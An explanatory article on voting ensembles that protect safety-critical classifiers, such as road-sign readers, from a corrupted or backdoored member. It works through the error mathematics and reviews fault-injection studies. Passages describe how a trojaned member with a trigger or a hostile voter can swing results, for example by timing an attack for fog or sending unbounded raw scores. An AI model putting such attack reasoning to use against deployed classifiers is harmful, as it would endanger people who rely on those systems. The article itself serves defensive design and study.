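# Voting ensembles as protection against a corrupted model in safety-critical classifiers

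## What is a voting ensemble, and how can one member be corrupted?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of road sign or files into harmless and malicious. Most modern classifiers are trained models, meaning a learning algorithm has set their internal numbers, called weights, from examples. A voting ensemble is a group of such models that all do the same job, plus a component that combines their answers by a vote. Engineers often build ensembles to improve accuracy. In a safety-critical classifier, where a wrong class can get somebody hurt, the vote can also keep one faulty or tampered model from deciding the result alone.

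A car can use a single model to read speed-limit signs. A camera photographs the sign, the model classifies it, and the car adjusts its speed. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) describes a "Speed Limit 20" sign that a model misreads as 70, so that the car might accelerate when it should drive slowly. The paper's example is an ordinary mistake by a working model. Now suppose that a memory fault changes some of the weights, or that somebody alters the model file before the carmaker installs it, and the model reads every 20 as 70. The speed control has no second model's answer to compare with the wrong one.

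That makes the model a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Even minor damage can be enough. In *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of malware detectors that run in hardware, the worst single fault in a neural network running alone stopped it from catching any malware. From the outside, a detector in that state looks the same as a working one that has found no malware.

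### Two more models and a voter

The remedy is to install two more models and add a voter, a component that collects the outputs of all three and applies a voting rule. The three models are the members of the ensemble. Gao and colleagues used three image-recognition networks of different design (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) and compared several voting rules, which fall into two families.

In a hard vote, each member names one class, and the class with the most votes wins. If two members read 20 and the damaged one reads 70, the car gets 20. If three members name three different classes, the majority rule of Gao and colleagues gives no output. Their formula is a little stricter than "most votes", since a class needs more than half of them. This makes no difference with three members, but if five members split two, one, one and one, the leading class would win under the looser rule but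 not under theirs.

In a soft vote, each member gives a probability for every class, the voter averages these, and the class with the highest average wins. This keeps information that a hard vote discards, and it can reverse the result. Suppose two members each give 55% to "20" and 45% to "70", while the third gives 5% and 95%. The hard vote is 20, by two to one. The averages are about 38% for 20 and 62% for 70, so the soft vote is 70. This helps if the third member has the clearest reading of the sign, but if that member is corrupted, its unfounded confidence overrides the other two.

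Either rule can also give more weight to the votes of more trusted members. But an ensemble in which one member can outvote the other two offers little more protection than a single model.

### Where the idea came from

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied how juries pool fallible judgements by voting between two outcomes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses Condorcet's theorem to explain why a group of mediocre detectors can make a good detector when combined.

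The engineering version dates from the early 1950s. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that each fail occasionally. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them produce. His sharper estimate of the benefit required the errors reaching the vote to be independent of one another, a condition that also matters for all later work.

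Ten years later, *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) described the scheme for space and military computers that had to keep running where nobody could repair them. In triple-modular redundancy, three identical modules do the same work and a voting circuit passes on the majority answer. A module could be a complete computer or as small as an adder. Each output was a single binary digit and the number of modules was odd, so a majority always existed, which is not guaranteed for a road-sign classifier with dozens of classes. Lyons and Vanderkulk also recognized that a single voting circuit could fail, so their main design uses three.

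Triplication works well against parts that wear out, but not against design mistakes, because every copy contains the same mistake. Programs do not wear out, and nearly all their faults are design faults, so running three copies of the same program gives little protection. In 1977 Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write two or more programs from the same specification, preferably in different languages and with different tools, and the system compares or votes on the results. The method relies on the conjecture that people who work separately will make different mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applies the idea to language models instead of human teams, simulating majority votes among three or five programs that the models wrote for the same problem.

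*N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) applies both traditions to trained models. As with ordinary software, running one model twice on the same input repeats any error. But a trained model differs from an ordinary program in two ways. Nobody writes it from a specification, so its errors come mainly from the training data and the learning algorithm. It is also sensitive to small changes in its input, and may misread one photograph of a sign but correctly read another taken from a slightly different angle. Machida therefore distinguishes two sources of diversity, or differences that make members fail on different cases. Model diversity comes from using different algorithms, training sets or developers. Input diversity comes from giving the members different views of the same thing, such as images from two cameras.

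One of Machida's designs relies on input diversity alone, running the same model on several inputs. Its protection against corruption depends on when the corruption happened. If a hardware fault corrupts one of three copies inside the car, the other two can outvote it. But if somebody altered the model before the carmaker copied it, all three copies are corrupted and their votes agree, so the voter can't detect the problem.

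### Five ways for a member to go wrong

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a paper from dependability research, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which a system delivers incorrect service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the car, the altered weights are the fault, the vote for 70 is an error, and a failure occurs only if the ensemble as a whole tells the car 70. Voting is meant to prevent the error from causing a failure.

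A corrupted member is one that no longer behaves as its makers intended, whether by accident or through tampering. The harm it can do depends on what it does instead, and the possibilities can be roughly ranked from least to most harmful.

1. A silent member gives no output. It has crashed, or its connection has.
2. A guessing member names classes at random, without regard to the sign in front of the camera.
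3. A member that is blind to some classes handles most signs normally and always gets certain ones wrong.
4. A member with a backdoor behaves normally until the input contains a trigger that somebody has chosen, such as a particular sticker on the sign, and then gives the answer that the same somebody wanted.
5. A hostile member votes, on every input, in whatever way does most harm.

Silence is the mildest failure because it is the easiest to recognise and adds no false vote. But Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, point out that a stopped component can be hard to tell from a slow one, so the voter needs a timer. If one of three members goes silent, the other two must agree to form a strict majority.

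A member that guesses at random spreads its wrong votes across the classes. If there are dozens of classes, its vote will seldom match another member's mistake. A classifier with only two classes lacks this protection, because all wrong votes on a given input go to the same class.

A member that is blind to certain classes concentrates its errors in those classes. In *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such blindness by training models to read handwritten digits while withholding three of the ten digits. When shown a withheld digit, such a model names one of the digits it was trained on, possibly with high confidence. Average accuracy can also mislead, because a member that is blind only to a rare class will score well on any test in which that class hardly appears.

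A backdoor, which the TrojAI report calls a "trojan", can leave the test score unchanged. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and a backdoor is a fault that someone has designed to stay dormant until the trigger appears. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance.

The hostile member, which picks the most damaging vote every time, is a worst-case assumption. Few real accidents would produce such a model, and even a capable attacker might not manage it. The assumption is useful because the designer usually can't know in advance what will go wrong. Any guarantee that holds with one hostile member also holds with one that is silent, guessing, blind or carrying a backdoor, provided the voting rule stays the same. But the assumption can be too pessimistic, because an ensemble that has no guarantee against a hostile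 member may still work perfectly well with a guessing one.

### Mistakes and attacks that are not corruption

A healthy member works as intended but still makes errors, such as misreading a sign that is obscured by fog or half hidden by a branch. The performance that the maker measured before installation includes these errors, but not the effects of later corruption.

Corruption in one member can combine with an ordinary error in another. In a three-member hard vote, the hostile member is outvoted whenever both healthy members are right. But if one healthy member mistakes the 20 for a 70, the hostile member can also vote 70, and 70 wins two to one. The probability of a wrong vote therefore depends on how often the healthy members err.

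In an attack on the input, somebody changes what the camera sees, or alters the image in small ways that a person would not notice, to make a model misread it. The members themselves are unchanged. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an external fault, one that comes from outside the system and does harm through a weakness within it. A corrupted member contributes one bad vote against two sound ones, but an altered image goes to all three members and may cause all of them to misclassify it. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several redundant parts.

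Backdoors fall between the two, since the attacker needs both a tampered model and a doctored input. But the tampering is what matters for the vote, because if only one member carries the backdoor, the other two should still classify a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

### Masking, detection and the safe fallback

Saltzer and Kaashoek use a flat tyre to explain the difference between detecting an error and masking it. A driver detects the error by noticing the flat, and masks it by fitting the spare and still arriving on time, so the person waiting never learns that anything went wrong. A voting ensemble can mask an error without detecting it. When two members read 20 and one reads 70, the ensemble gives the car 20, and nobody has to work out which member was wrong or why.

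Only two members are needed to detect a disagreement, but they can't settle it. Similarly, a ship's crew whose two chronometers show different times knows only that one of them is wrong. A NASA document on spaceborne computers describes some machines that switch in an unpowered spare after discovering a permanent fault, and others that use triple redundancy and majority voting. The first kind depends on its fault detection, while the second can keep working without detecting the fault first but has to run everything three times.

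Masking an error also hides the evidence that a member is faulty. Suppose one member of the car's ensemble becomes corrupted in March. The other two outvote it, and the car drives as before. If a second member goes wrong in June, the one healthy member left can be outvoted, and nobody will have had any warning. This is why Saltzer and Kaashoek want every fault-tolerant module to report when it has masked an error. With trained models, these reports need interpretation. A healthy member will also sometimes dissent over a blurred or dirty sign, so a single dissenting vote is weak evidence of corruption.

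When the voter has no good answer, it can abstain, which means it gives no classification and hands over to a safe fallback. Saltzer and Kaashoek call a component that reports its own doubtful output "fail-fast", and they do not count a correct report of this kind as a failure. The worst behaviour on their list is failing without warning, as the lone damaged model did at the start.

Abstention helps only if the system has a safe fallback. For the car, this might mean keeping to the lower of two possible limits or returning control to the driver. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, on an aircraft computer called SIFT, describes how the crews of airliners at the time could take over a failed computer's function or do without it. Some systems have no such fallback, and for them an abstention is another failure. Even a good fallback has drawbacks each time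 it is used, and a corrupted member may be able to trigger it. Under a rule that requires unanimity, one hostile member can force an abstention on every sign, so the fallback has to be acceptable even if the car uses it all day.

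## How much protection does a majority vote promise on paper?

The calculation starts from the error rate q, the share of inputs that one healthy member misclassifies. The examples below mostly use q = 0.05 and a task with two classes, such as telling a "Speed Limit 20" sign from a "Speed Limit 70" sign. With two classes, all wrong votes agree, which simplifies the arithmetic and makes this the hardest case for a majority vote.

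### Three healthy members

A three-member hard vote goes wrong when two or three members are wrong. Suppose that the errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. A particular pair is then wrong, with the third member right, on a share q²(1 − q) of inputs. There are three such pairs, and all three members are wrong together on a share q³. Adding these up gives the error of the ensemble:

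3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

At q = 0.05 this is 0.00725, or about 0.7%. The ensemble makes roughly one seventh of the errors of a single member.

The formula equals q only at 0, 1/2 and 1. The vote is better than a single member when q is below 1/2 and worse when q is above it. Lyons and Vanderkulk, who derived the same expression for the reliability of computer modules, concluded that redundancy makes reliable equipment more reliable but can make unreliable equipment worse. In their example, a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure has a 37% chance of lasting that long. By their formula, three such computers with a perfect voter have only a 31% chance. They reached 95% by dividing the computer into 60 modules and triplicating each one, with votes in between. Classifiers of different design have no matching internal parts to vote on, so an ensemble of them normally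 votes only once, at the end, and its members must already be reliable.

Adding healthy members reduces error, but by less each time. In *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) calculated the gain from adding two members to an odd-sized ensemble. The new members can change the result only where the existing vote was decided by a margin of one. At q = 0.05, going from one member to three removes 4.3 percentage points of error, going from three to five removes another 0.6, and going from five to seven removes 0.1. The paper also proves that if the members are independent and equally accurate, and the two classes are equally common, no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors than a majority vote.

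### One corrupted member in three

Now let the third member go bad. In *Probabilistic Logics*, von Neumann gave a formula for three inputs with different error rates. If two members are healthy with error rate q and the third has error rate c, it reduces to:

q² + 2q(1 − q)c

The first term covers the inputs on which both healthy members are wrong, so the third can't correct the result. The second covers the inputs on which the healthy members disagree, so the third member's vote decides the result. At q = 0.05, the healthy members agree on the wrong class on 0.25% of inputs and disagree on 9.5%. They are both right on the remaining 90.25%, where the third member can't change the result.

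If one of the three members guesses at random, c = 1/2 and the formula reduces to q. The ensemble is then only as accurate as one healthy model, with an error of 5% at q = 0.05.

A hostile member always votes for the wrong class, so c = 1 and the vote's error becomes 2q − q². With q = 0.05, that is 9.75%, nearly twice the error of one healthy model. Training better models doesn't change the ratio much. With q = 0.01, the error is 1.99%, again about double.

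An ensemble is still a better choice than a single model, because the designer doesn't know in advance which model will turn hostile, and a lone hostile model is wrong on every input. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of turning hostile, independently of the others. Averaged over many cars, a lone model then errs on 5.95% of inputs and a three-member ensemble on about 1.0%. Almost all of the benefit comes from the independence, though, and the vote adds nothing if whatever corrupts one member corrupts all three.

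Von Neumann also remarked that a unit which is wrong more than half the time becomes useful again if its output is redefined as the opposite. Reversing a hostile member's vote could likewise give a perfect classifier, but this requires identifying the hostile member. That member would also start voting for the right class once its vote was reversed, so the reversal would produce a wrong answer.

If a member has a backdoor, the error rate for a hostile member applies only to inputs that carry the trigger. If one sign in a thousand has the sticker on it, the average error of the ensemble barely moves from 0.7%. But the attacker cares about the chance of success on the chosen sign, which the vote cuts from near certainty to 9.75%. That figure is an average over all signs, and an attacker who can wait for fog has better odds. If each healthy member misreads, say, 40% of signs in fog, and the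 errors are independent, the attack succeeds 64% of the time.

So far the same member has been hostile on every input. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a stronger attacker, who may corrupt a different set of members each time. This could be someone who alters messages on their way to the voter. If the attacker sees the three votes and may then change any one of them, the result is safe only when all three members were right, so the error rises to 1 − (1 − q)³, or 14.3%.

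Replacing majority with another voting rule would do little to stop this attacker. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) covers two-way voting rules that are balanced, meaning that half of all possible combinations of votes lead to each outcome. Among these rules, majority has the fewest combinations in which an attacker who can change a given number of votes can change the outcome. With three voters, an attacker who can change one vote can overturn six of the eight combinations under majority, and all eight under a balanced rule that follows the first member's vote. Majority protects the two unanimous combinations, and good members are unanimous most of the time.

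### How many members does it take?

Take n members, with n odd, of which f are hostile. The hostile members contribute f wrong votes on every input, and a wrong majority needs (n + 1)/2 votes, so the ensemble fails when at least (n + 1)/2 − f of the healthy members are also wrong. Write h = n − f for the number of healthy members, and C(h, k) for the number of ways to choose k of them. With independent errors,

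ensemble error = sum of C(h, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ʰ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 − f up to h

With f = 0 this is the standard binomial formula for majority voting. The table gives the results for small ensembles.

| Members | Hostile | Healthy errors needed to lose the vote | Ensemble error at q = 5% | Ensemble error at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 9.75% | 2.0% |
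| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 14.3% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 0.02% | below 0.0001% |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 18.5% | 3.9% |

The third column explains most of the pattern. If one error by a healthy model is enough to make the vote wrong, the ensemble is worse than a single healthy model. If it takes two, the ensemble's error rate depends on q² and falls quickly as the members improve.

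These figures conflict with a well-known rule of fault-tolerant computing, which is that 2f + 1 components can withstand f arbitrary failures. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, a tutorial from 1990, gives the reasoning. The replicas all run the same deterministic program on the same requests, so every working replica produces the same correct output, and f + 1 correct outputs outvote f bad ones. (If failed replicas only ever fall silent, f + 1 are enough in total. Protocols in which the replicas must agree among themselves need more, typically 3f + 1.)

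Healthy classifiers don't satisfy Schneider's premise, because they make mistakes. If f of the 2f + 1 members are hostile, all f + 1 healthy members must be right for the majority to be right. If each healthy member errs independently with probability q, the ensemble's error is 1 − (1 − q)^(f + 1), which is zero only if q is zero. The error also grows with f. At q = 5%, it is 9.75% for three members, 14.3% for five and 18.5% for seven.

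Two extra members, for a total of 2f + 3, reduce the error rate substantially because the vote is still correct when one healthy member errs. At q = 0.05, the error rate is 1.4% for five members with one hostile, 2.3% for seven with two, and 3.3% for nine with three, all below the 5% of a single healthy model. A designer who expects at most one hostile member should therefore treat five members, not three, as the minimum, provided that the healthy members are reasonably accurate. Five members with one hostile beat a single healthy model only if q is below about 23%.

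In a very large ensemble, the share of hostile members matters more than their number. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* cites an extension of Condorcet's theorem to voters of unequal ability. Under this extension, the majority vote is almost surely right as the ensemble grows, as long as the voters are right more than half the time on average. A hostile member counts as a voter who is never right. If the healthy members are right 95% of the time, the average stays above one half until about 47% of the members are hostile.

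The limit is much lower on harder inputs. If healthy members read a certain sign correctly only 60% of the time, a hostile share of one sixth is enough to bring the panel's average accuracy down to one half. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) makes the general point that the fraction of voters an adversary must control depends on the size of the panel and on how clear the case is. Tipping a decision that was already close is much easier than capturing a majority of the voters.

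### When healthy members make the same mistakes

Every figure so far depends on the models' errors being independent. Two healthy models often misread the same sign, so the formulas have to allow for shared errors.

Machida defines the overlap between two models as the number of inputs that both get wrong, divided by the number that the more accurate one gets wrong. If both models have error rate q, both are wrong on a fraction overlap × q of inputs. If their errors are independent, the overlap equals q, so at q = 0.05 each model shares only one in twenty of its errors with the other.

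For three healthy members with the same overlap in every pair, the ensemble error is 3 × overlap × q − 2t, where q is each member's error rate and t is the share of inputs on which all three are wrong. The formula subtracts 2t because adding up the three pairs counts those inputs three times. Pairwise overlap alone therefore doesn't determine the ensemble error. With q = 5% and an overlap of 50%, the error is 2.5% if every shared mistake involves all three members and 7.5% if every shared mistake involves only two.

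The second figure is worse than one member's 5%, even with nothing corrupted, and it is the worst possible. A wrong majority requires at least two wrong votes, and the three members together cast wrong votes at a rate of 3q, so the ensemble can't be wrong on more than 1.5q of inputs. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 patterns in which three classifiers can each get exactly six of ten objects right. The majority was right on between four and nine objects, depending on the pattern, against an expected 6.5 under independence. Twelve patterns beat independence and five were worse than a single classifier. The best result came from errors that overlapped less than independent errors would. Kuncheva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which patterns are likely in practice.

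When one of the three members is hostile, overlap between the healthy members' errors lowers the ensemble's failure rate instead of raising it. The ensemble fails whenever at least one of the two healthy members is wrong, so its failure rate is the sum of their error rates minus the share of inputs on which both are wrong, or 2q − (overlap × q). The more their errors coincide, the fewer inputs on which the hostile member's vote decides the result.

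| Overlap between healthy members | Error, three healthy (q = 5%) | Error, two healthy and one hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.7% | 9.75% |
| 20% | 1% to 3% | 9% |
| 50% | 2.5% to 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

When their errors overlap fully, the two healthy members act as one model with two votes. They always outvote the hostile member, but the ensemble never corrects an ordinary mistake. This protection is a poor reason to prefer similar members, since the ensemble gives up most of its everyday benefit for a modest gain when one member is hostile. The gain also disappears in larger ensembles. With one hostile member in five, at least two healthy members must err for the vote to be wrong, and overlap makes simultaneous errors more likely. Full overlap would raise that ensemble's error rate from 1.4% to 5%.

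The formula that assumes independent failures can greatly underestimate how often a majority vote fails. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary programs rather than classifiers. It formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from 48 programs written by AI agents and ran each group on a million inputs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a voting trio on 131. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed on less than one. Voting removed about two thirds of the failures, a worthwhile reduction, but left hundreds of times more than the formula predicts.

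Which of those two descriptions is more useful depends on the application. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* proposes measuring redundancy effectiveness, the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting actually delivers. For the average failure counts above, it is about 66%. That number is relevant for a product where any improvement is welcome, but an engineer who has to show that failures are rarer than some fixed limit needs the count of failures that remain.

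A designer can measure the votes instead of assuming how the members' errors overlap. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (2019) gives a bound for majority votes in which an attacker can corrupt at most c members on any one input. The designer runs the healthy ensemble on labelled test inputs and measures the share on which the right class leads by too little to survive c corrupted votes. For three members and c = 1, these are the inputs that at least one member gets wrong. The probability that the true error under attack exceeds the measured share by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²), where m is the number of test inputs. With 10,000 test inputs, the chance of exceeding it by more than two percentage points is at most about 0.03%. The bound holds however the members' errors overlap, but the test inputs must be a fair sample of what the car will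 meet, so a sample taken in summer won't bound the error in snow.

### More than two classes

When there are dozens of classes, healthy members that make errors may choose different wrong classes. Suppose there are 43 classes, as in a German traffic-sign benchmark, and errors are spread evenly over the 42 wrong ones. Three healthy members still fail to produce a majority for the right class on 0.7% of inputs, but two of them agree on the same wrong class on only about 0.02%. On the rest of that 0.7%, no class has a majority, so the ensemble gives no output.

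A guessing member is much less dangerous here than in the two-class case. With two healthy members and one guesser, the ensemble gives a wrong class on about 0.2% of inputs, down from 5%. However, it gives no output on about 9%, and whether that counts as harm depends on the fallback.

A hostile member may do as much damage with many classes as with two. If it has information about which mistake a healthy member has made, it can vote the same way, and the error is 9.75% as before. Without that information it has to predict the mistake, and it would match about one time in 42 if mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong signs. In practice some signs look alike and the likely mistake is easy to predict, so the two-class figures remain the safe ones to plan with.

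When the class with the most votes wins even without a majority, the designer can attach a guarantee to each result. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) subtract the runner-up's vote count from the winner's, subtract one more if a tie would go to the runner-up, then halve the result and round down. This gives the number of members an attacker could control without changing the outcome. They devised the method for poisoned training data, with each member trained on a separate part of the data, but the calculation applies however a member was corrupted.

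The gap between the winner and the runner-up is halved because one captured member can close it by two votes. *Run-Off Election* (2023) explains that this happens when the member switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, while a switch from the winner to a third class closes the gap by only one. Suppose seven members cast five votes for 20, one for 70 and one for 50. The gap is four, so two captured members can produce a tie between 20 and 70 at three votes each. The vote is therefore guaranteed to withstand two captured members if ties go to 20, but only one if they go to 70. This guarantees only that the result stays the same, even if the members would have chosen the wrong class with none of them captured.

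### Soft votes

The outcome of a soft vote depends on the margin, which is the average probability of the leading class minus that of its nearest rival. Each of the n members contributes its own difference between the two probabilities, divided by n. That difference ranges from −1, when the member gives the rival a probability of 1, to +1, when it gives the leader a probability of 1. Replacing one member therefore changes the margin by at most 2/n. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) states the same limit for hard votes, the special case in which every member gives one class a probability of 1.

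With three members, 2/n is two thirds, which is large. Suppose the two healthy members both read the sign as 20. A hostile third member can contribute −1, so the healthy members' differences must add up to more than 1 to win the soft vote. With only two classes, they must give the right class an average probability of more than 75%. If each gives 70% to "20", they win a hard vote against the hostile member but lose the soft vote.

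With three members, the soft vote can't make up for this in other cases. If either healthy member is wrong, its difference is negative and the other's is at most +1, so their sum is less than 1 and the hostile member wins. A three-member soft vote with one hostile member is therefore never more accurate than the hard vote in the two-class case, and is often less accurate. In larger ensembles, either method can be more accurate. With four healthy members and one hostile, two confident correct members can outweigh the hostile member and two slightly mistaken ones, where a hard vote would lose three to two.

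The 2/n limit is most useful when healthy members are confident and agree. Dhasade and colleagues tested 17 members, four of them hostile, so the attackers could move the margin by up to 8/17, or 0.47. The members had trained on unequal shares of the data and often disagreed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, plain averaging classified only 24.6% of images correctly under the strongest of six attacks.

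Dhasade and colleagues also analysed a more cautious average that discards the f highest and f lowest probabilities for each class. They proved that f corrupted members can't change its decision if the gap between the top two classes in the healthy members' average is large enough compared with the spread of the members' probabilities. Their formula requires a gap of about 5.6 times that spread (measured as a standard deviation) when four of 17 members are corrupted, and about 9.9 times when one in three is. The gap matters because even a small shift from the healthy average can swap the top two classes when they are nearly level.

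This protection depends on each member's output being limited. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number, and then converts the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to one. If the voter adds up raw scores instead of probabilities, one member can change the total margin by any amount. Two healthy members that each put 20 ahead of 70 by 8 points lose to a third that puts 70 ahead by 17. A hundred healthy members with the same margin would lose if the corrupted member gave 70 a score of a million. A memory fault can cause this without an attacker by turning an ordinary number into an enormous one.

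*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proved the equivalent result for computers that jointly train a model by proposing changes to its weights. No weighted sum of the proposals, including the plain average, withstands even one hostile contributor. Dhasade and colleagues saw the effect in CoPuR, an earlier defence that works on raw scores and tries to clean up the members' answers before combining them. As they multiplied the hostile scores by larger factors, CoPuR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell nearly to that of random guessing.

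The voter also has to enforce the ceiling, either by converting each member's scores to probabilities itself or by rejecting any set of probabilities that contains a number outside the range from 0 to 1 or doesn't add up to 1. If members convert their own scores and the voter doesn't check the results, a corrupted member can send a "probability" of 1,000.

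## What happened when researchers corrupted a member on purpose?

The formulas for a hostile member describe the worst case. A damaged or badly trained model may do much less harm. Researchers measure how much by fault injection, which means damaging a component on purpose and observing the effect on the system. Most of the ensembles they tested still worked well with one bad member, but that member was usually far from hostile, and the task was often easy for the healthy members.

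### A member that never saw three of the digits

Kovács and colleagues trained five simple kinds of neural network on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The networks ranged from a linear classifier to small convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. For each kind, they trained 17 healthy models on all ten digits and 28 corrupted models on only seven. They drew 100 random ensembles of five healthy models, replaced one member in each with a corrupted model of the same kind, and took a soft vote.

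Averaged over the 100 ensembles, accuracy fell by at most 0.16 percentage points, from 92.57% to 92.41% for the linear classifiers. In 11 of the study's 20 combinations of network type and missing digits, the ensemble with the corrupted member was slightly more accurate than the healthy one. Kovács and colleagues attribute these gains to chance and to the mildness of the corruption, and the drops are also too small to mean much.

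Accuracy also understates the effect. In one set of linear ensembles, the corrupted member changed 1.21% of decisions, but accuracy fell by only 0.12 points. Most of the changes either corrected an earlier mistake, which offset a new one, or replaced one wrong digit with another. The convolutional ensembles changed their decision on only about 0.3% of images.

The corruption is easier to see in the margin between the probabilities of the two leading digits, which shrank by up to about 12%. For one of the convolutional networks, the average margin fell from 0.977 to 0.861, which is roughly what a confidently wrong member would cause. If five members all give the right digit a probability near 1, and one of them then gives a wrong digit that probability instead, the margin on that image falls from about 1 to 0.6. The three digits missing from the corrupted member's training data make up about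 three tenths of the images, so the average should fall by about 0.12, close to the measured 0.116. The corrupted member was therefore probably quite harmful on those digits, but four healthy members were enough to outvote it.

A hostile member could not have done much more harm to this ensemble. One member of five can shift the margin by at most 0.4, and an average margin of 0.977 means that at most about 4% of images have a margin of 0.4 or less. No replacement member could have changed the decision on the other 96%. For the linear classifiers, whose average margin was 0.844, the same reasoning guarantees this for only 74% of images. Much of the robustness therefore comes from MNIST being easy, since healthy models are nearly certain of every digit and a bad member can rarely change the decision. A bad member could change more decisions on a harder task, such as classifying road signs in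 fog.

### Why a solver still found failures

Kovács and colleagues then applied a stricter test, checking whether there was any input at all on which the healthy ensemble and the ensemble with a corrupted member output different digits. They used a solver called Marabou, which represents the networks as equations and inequalities and either finds such an input or proves that none exists. They built 50 ensembles for each kind of network and allowed the solver 20 minutes per task.

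In most of the cases it could finish, the solver found an input that changed the decision, and in some it proved that there was none. It ran out of memory every time on the convolutional networks, the kind a designer would be most likely to use for images. One of those problems had about 260,000 variables, compared with 864 for the linear classifiers.

These results are compatible with the tiny loss of accuracy. The experiment counted how often the decision changed on images of handwritten digits, while the solver searched for a single input that changed it and could combine the 784 pixels in ways that no handwriting would. Two ensembles that differ in one member will usually have slightly different boundaries between digits such as 4 and 9, so they will classify some image near the boundary differently. Swapping one healthy member for another would probably produce such images too. The existence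 of one is therefore weak evidence of danger from accidental corruption, but it matters more if an attacker can choose the input as well as corrupt the member.

The solver also checked a different voting rule from the one in the experiment, which averaged probabilities. Marabou can't represent the step that turns raw scores into probabilities, so Kovács and colleagues removed it and added up the raw scores. The two rules can disagree even on identical outputs. Suppose one member puts 4 ahead of 9 by ten points, and four members each put 9 ahead by one point. Then 4 wins by six points when the scores are summed, but 9 gets about 58% when the probabilities are averaged. An input that changes the winner under summed scores may therefore not change it under averaged probabilities, so a proof about summed scores doesn't carry over to the ensembles in the experiment.

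The proofs are also narrower than the paper's conclusion, which refers to "any single-model failure". Each solver task compared the healthy ensemble with one corrupted replacement, so each proof covers only that replacement. A few of the reported failures were false alarms, in which both ensembles predicted the same digit but the solver's numerical tolerance of 0.001 made them look different.

### Bad training data for every member, or for one

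Corruption can also begin in the training data and may then reach the whole ensemble. For their 2021 paper *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues corrupted training data by giving random examples wrong labels, deleting some examples or repeating others. They then trained seven networks of different designs on the same faulty data and took a majority vote.

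One test image was a 70 km/h speed-limit sign. After training on data with 30% wrong labels, a single network classified it as a sign for a right-hand curve. Four of the ensemble's seven networks still classified it correctly, so the ensemble did too. With 50% wrong labels, four of the seven misclassified it, each as a different sign. A strict majority rule gives no output in this case, which can serve as a warning to the driver. A rule that accepts the class with the most votes would have given the right answer, because the correct sign got three votes and each wrong sign got one.

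The table compares the accuracy of the ensemble and its best single member on photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Training data | Photographs: ensemble | Photographs: best member | Signs: ensemble | Signs: best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| 30% repeated | 86.9% | 84.6% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| 30% deleted | 82.0% | 79.4% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
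| 30% wrong labels | 79.9% | 72.7% | 91.6% | 89.0% |

With clean data the best member beat the ensemble, but with 30% wrong labels the ensemble led by about seven points on photographs and nearly three on signs. This comparison puts the ensemble at a disadvantage, because the best member is identified after the test, while a designer has to choose a model beforehand. Chan and colleagues found that the most accurate networks on clean data were not always the most resilient to faulty data.

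The ensemble gave less protection as the share of wrong labels rose. Chan and colleagues took the test images that all seven networks had classified correctly after clean training and counted how many the ensemble got wrong after faulty training. With 30% wrong labels, it misclassified 17.2% of the photographs and 0.6% of the signs. With 50%, it misclassified 38.6% and 8.2%. With 80%, the ensemble did as poorly as the individual networks. Going from five to seven networks improved the ensemble's ability to separate sound decisions from doubtful ones less than going from three to five did.

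The vote helped even though every member had learned from the same bad data, probably because the wrong labels were random. The networks therefore made different mistakes, and their wrong votes were split among different answers. If somebody relabelled every 20 sign as a 70, all seven networks would tend to learn the same error and the vote would pass it on. Chan and colleagues didn't test that kind of fault.

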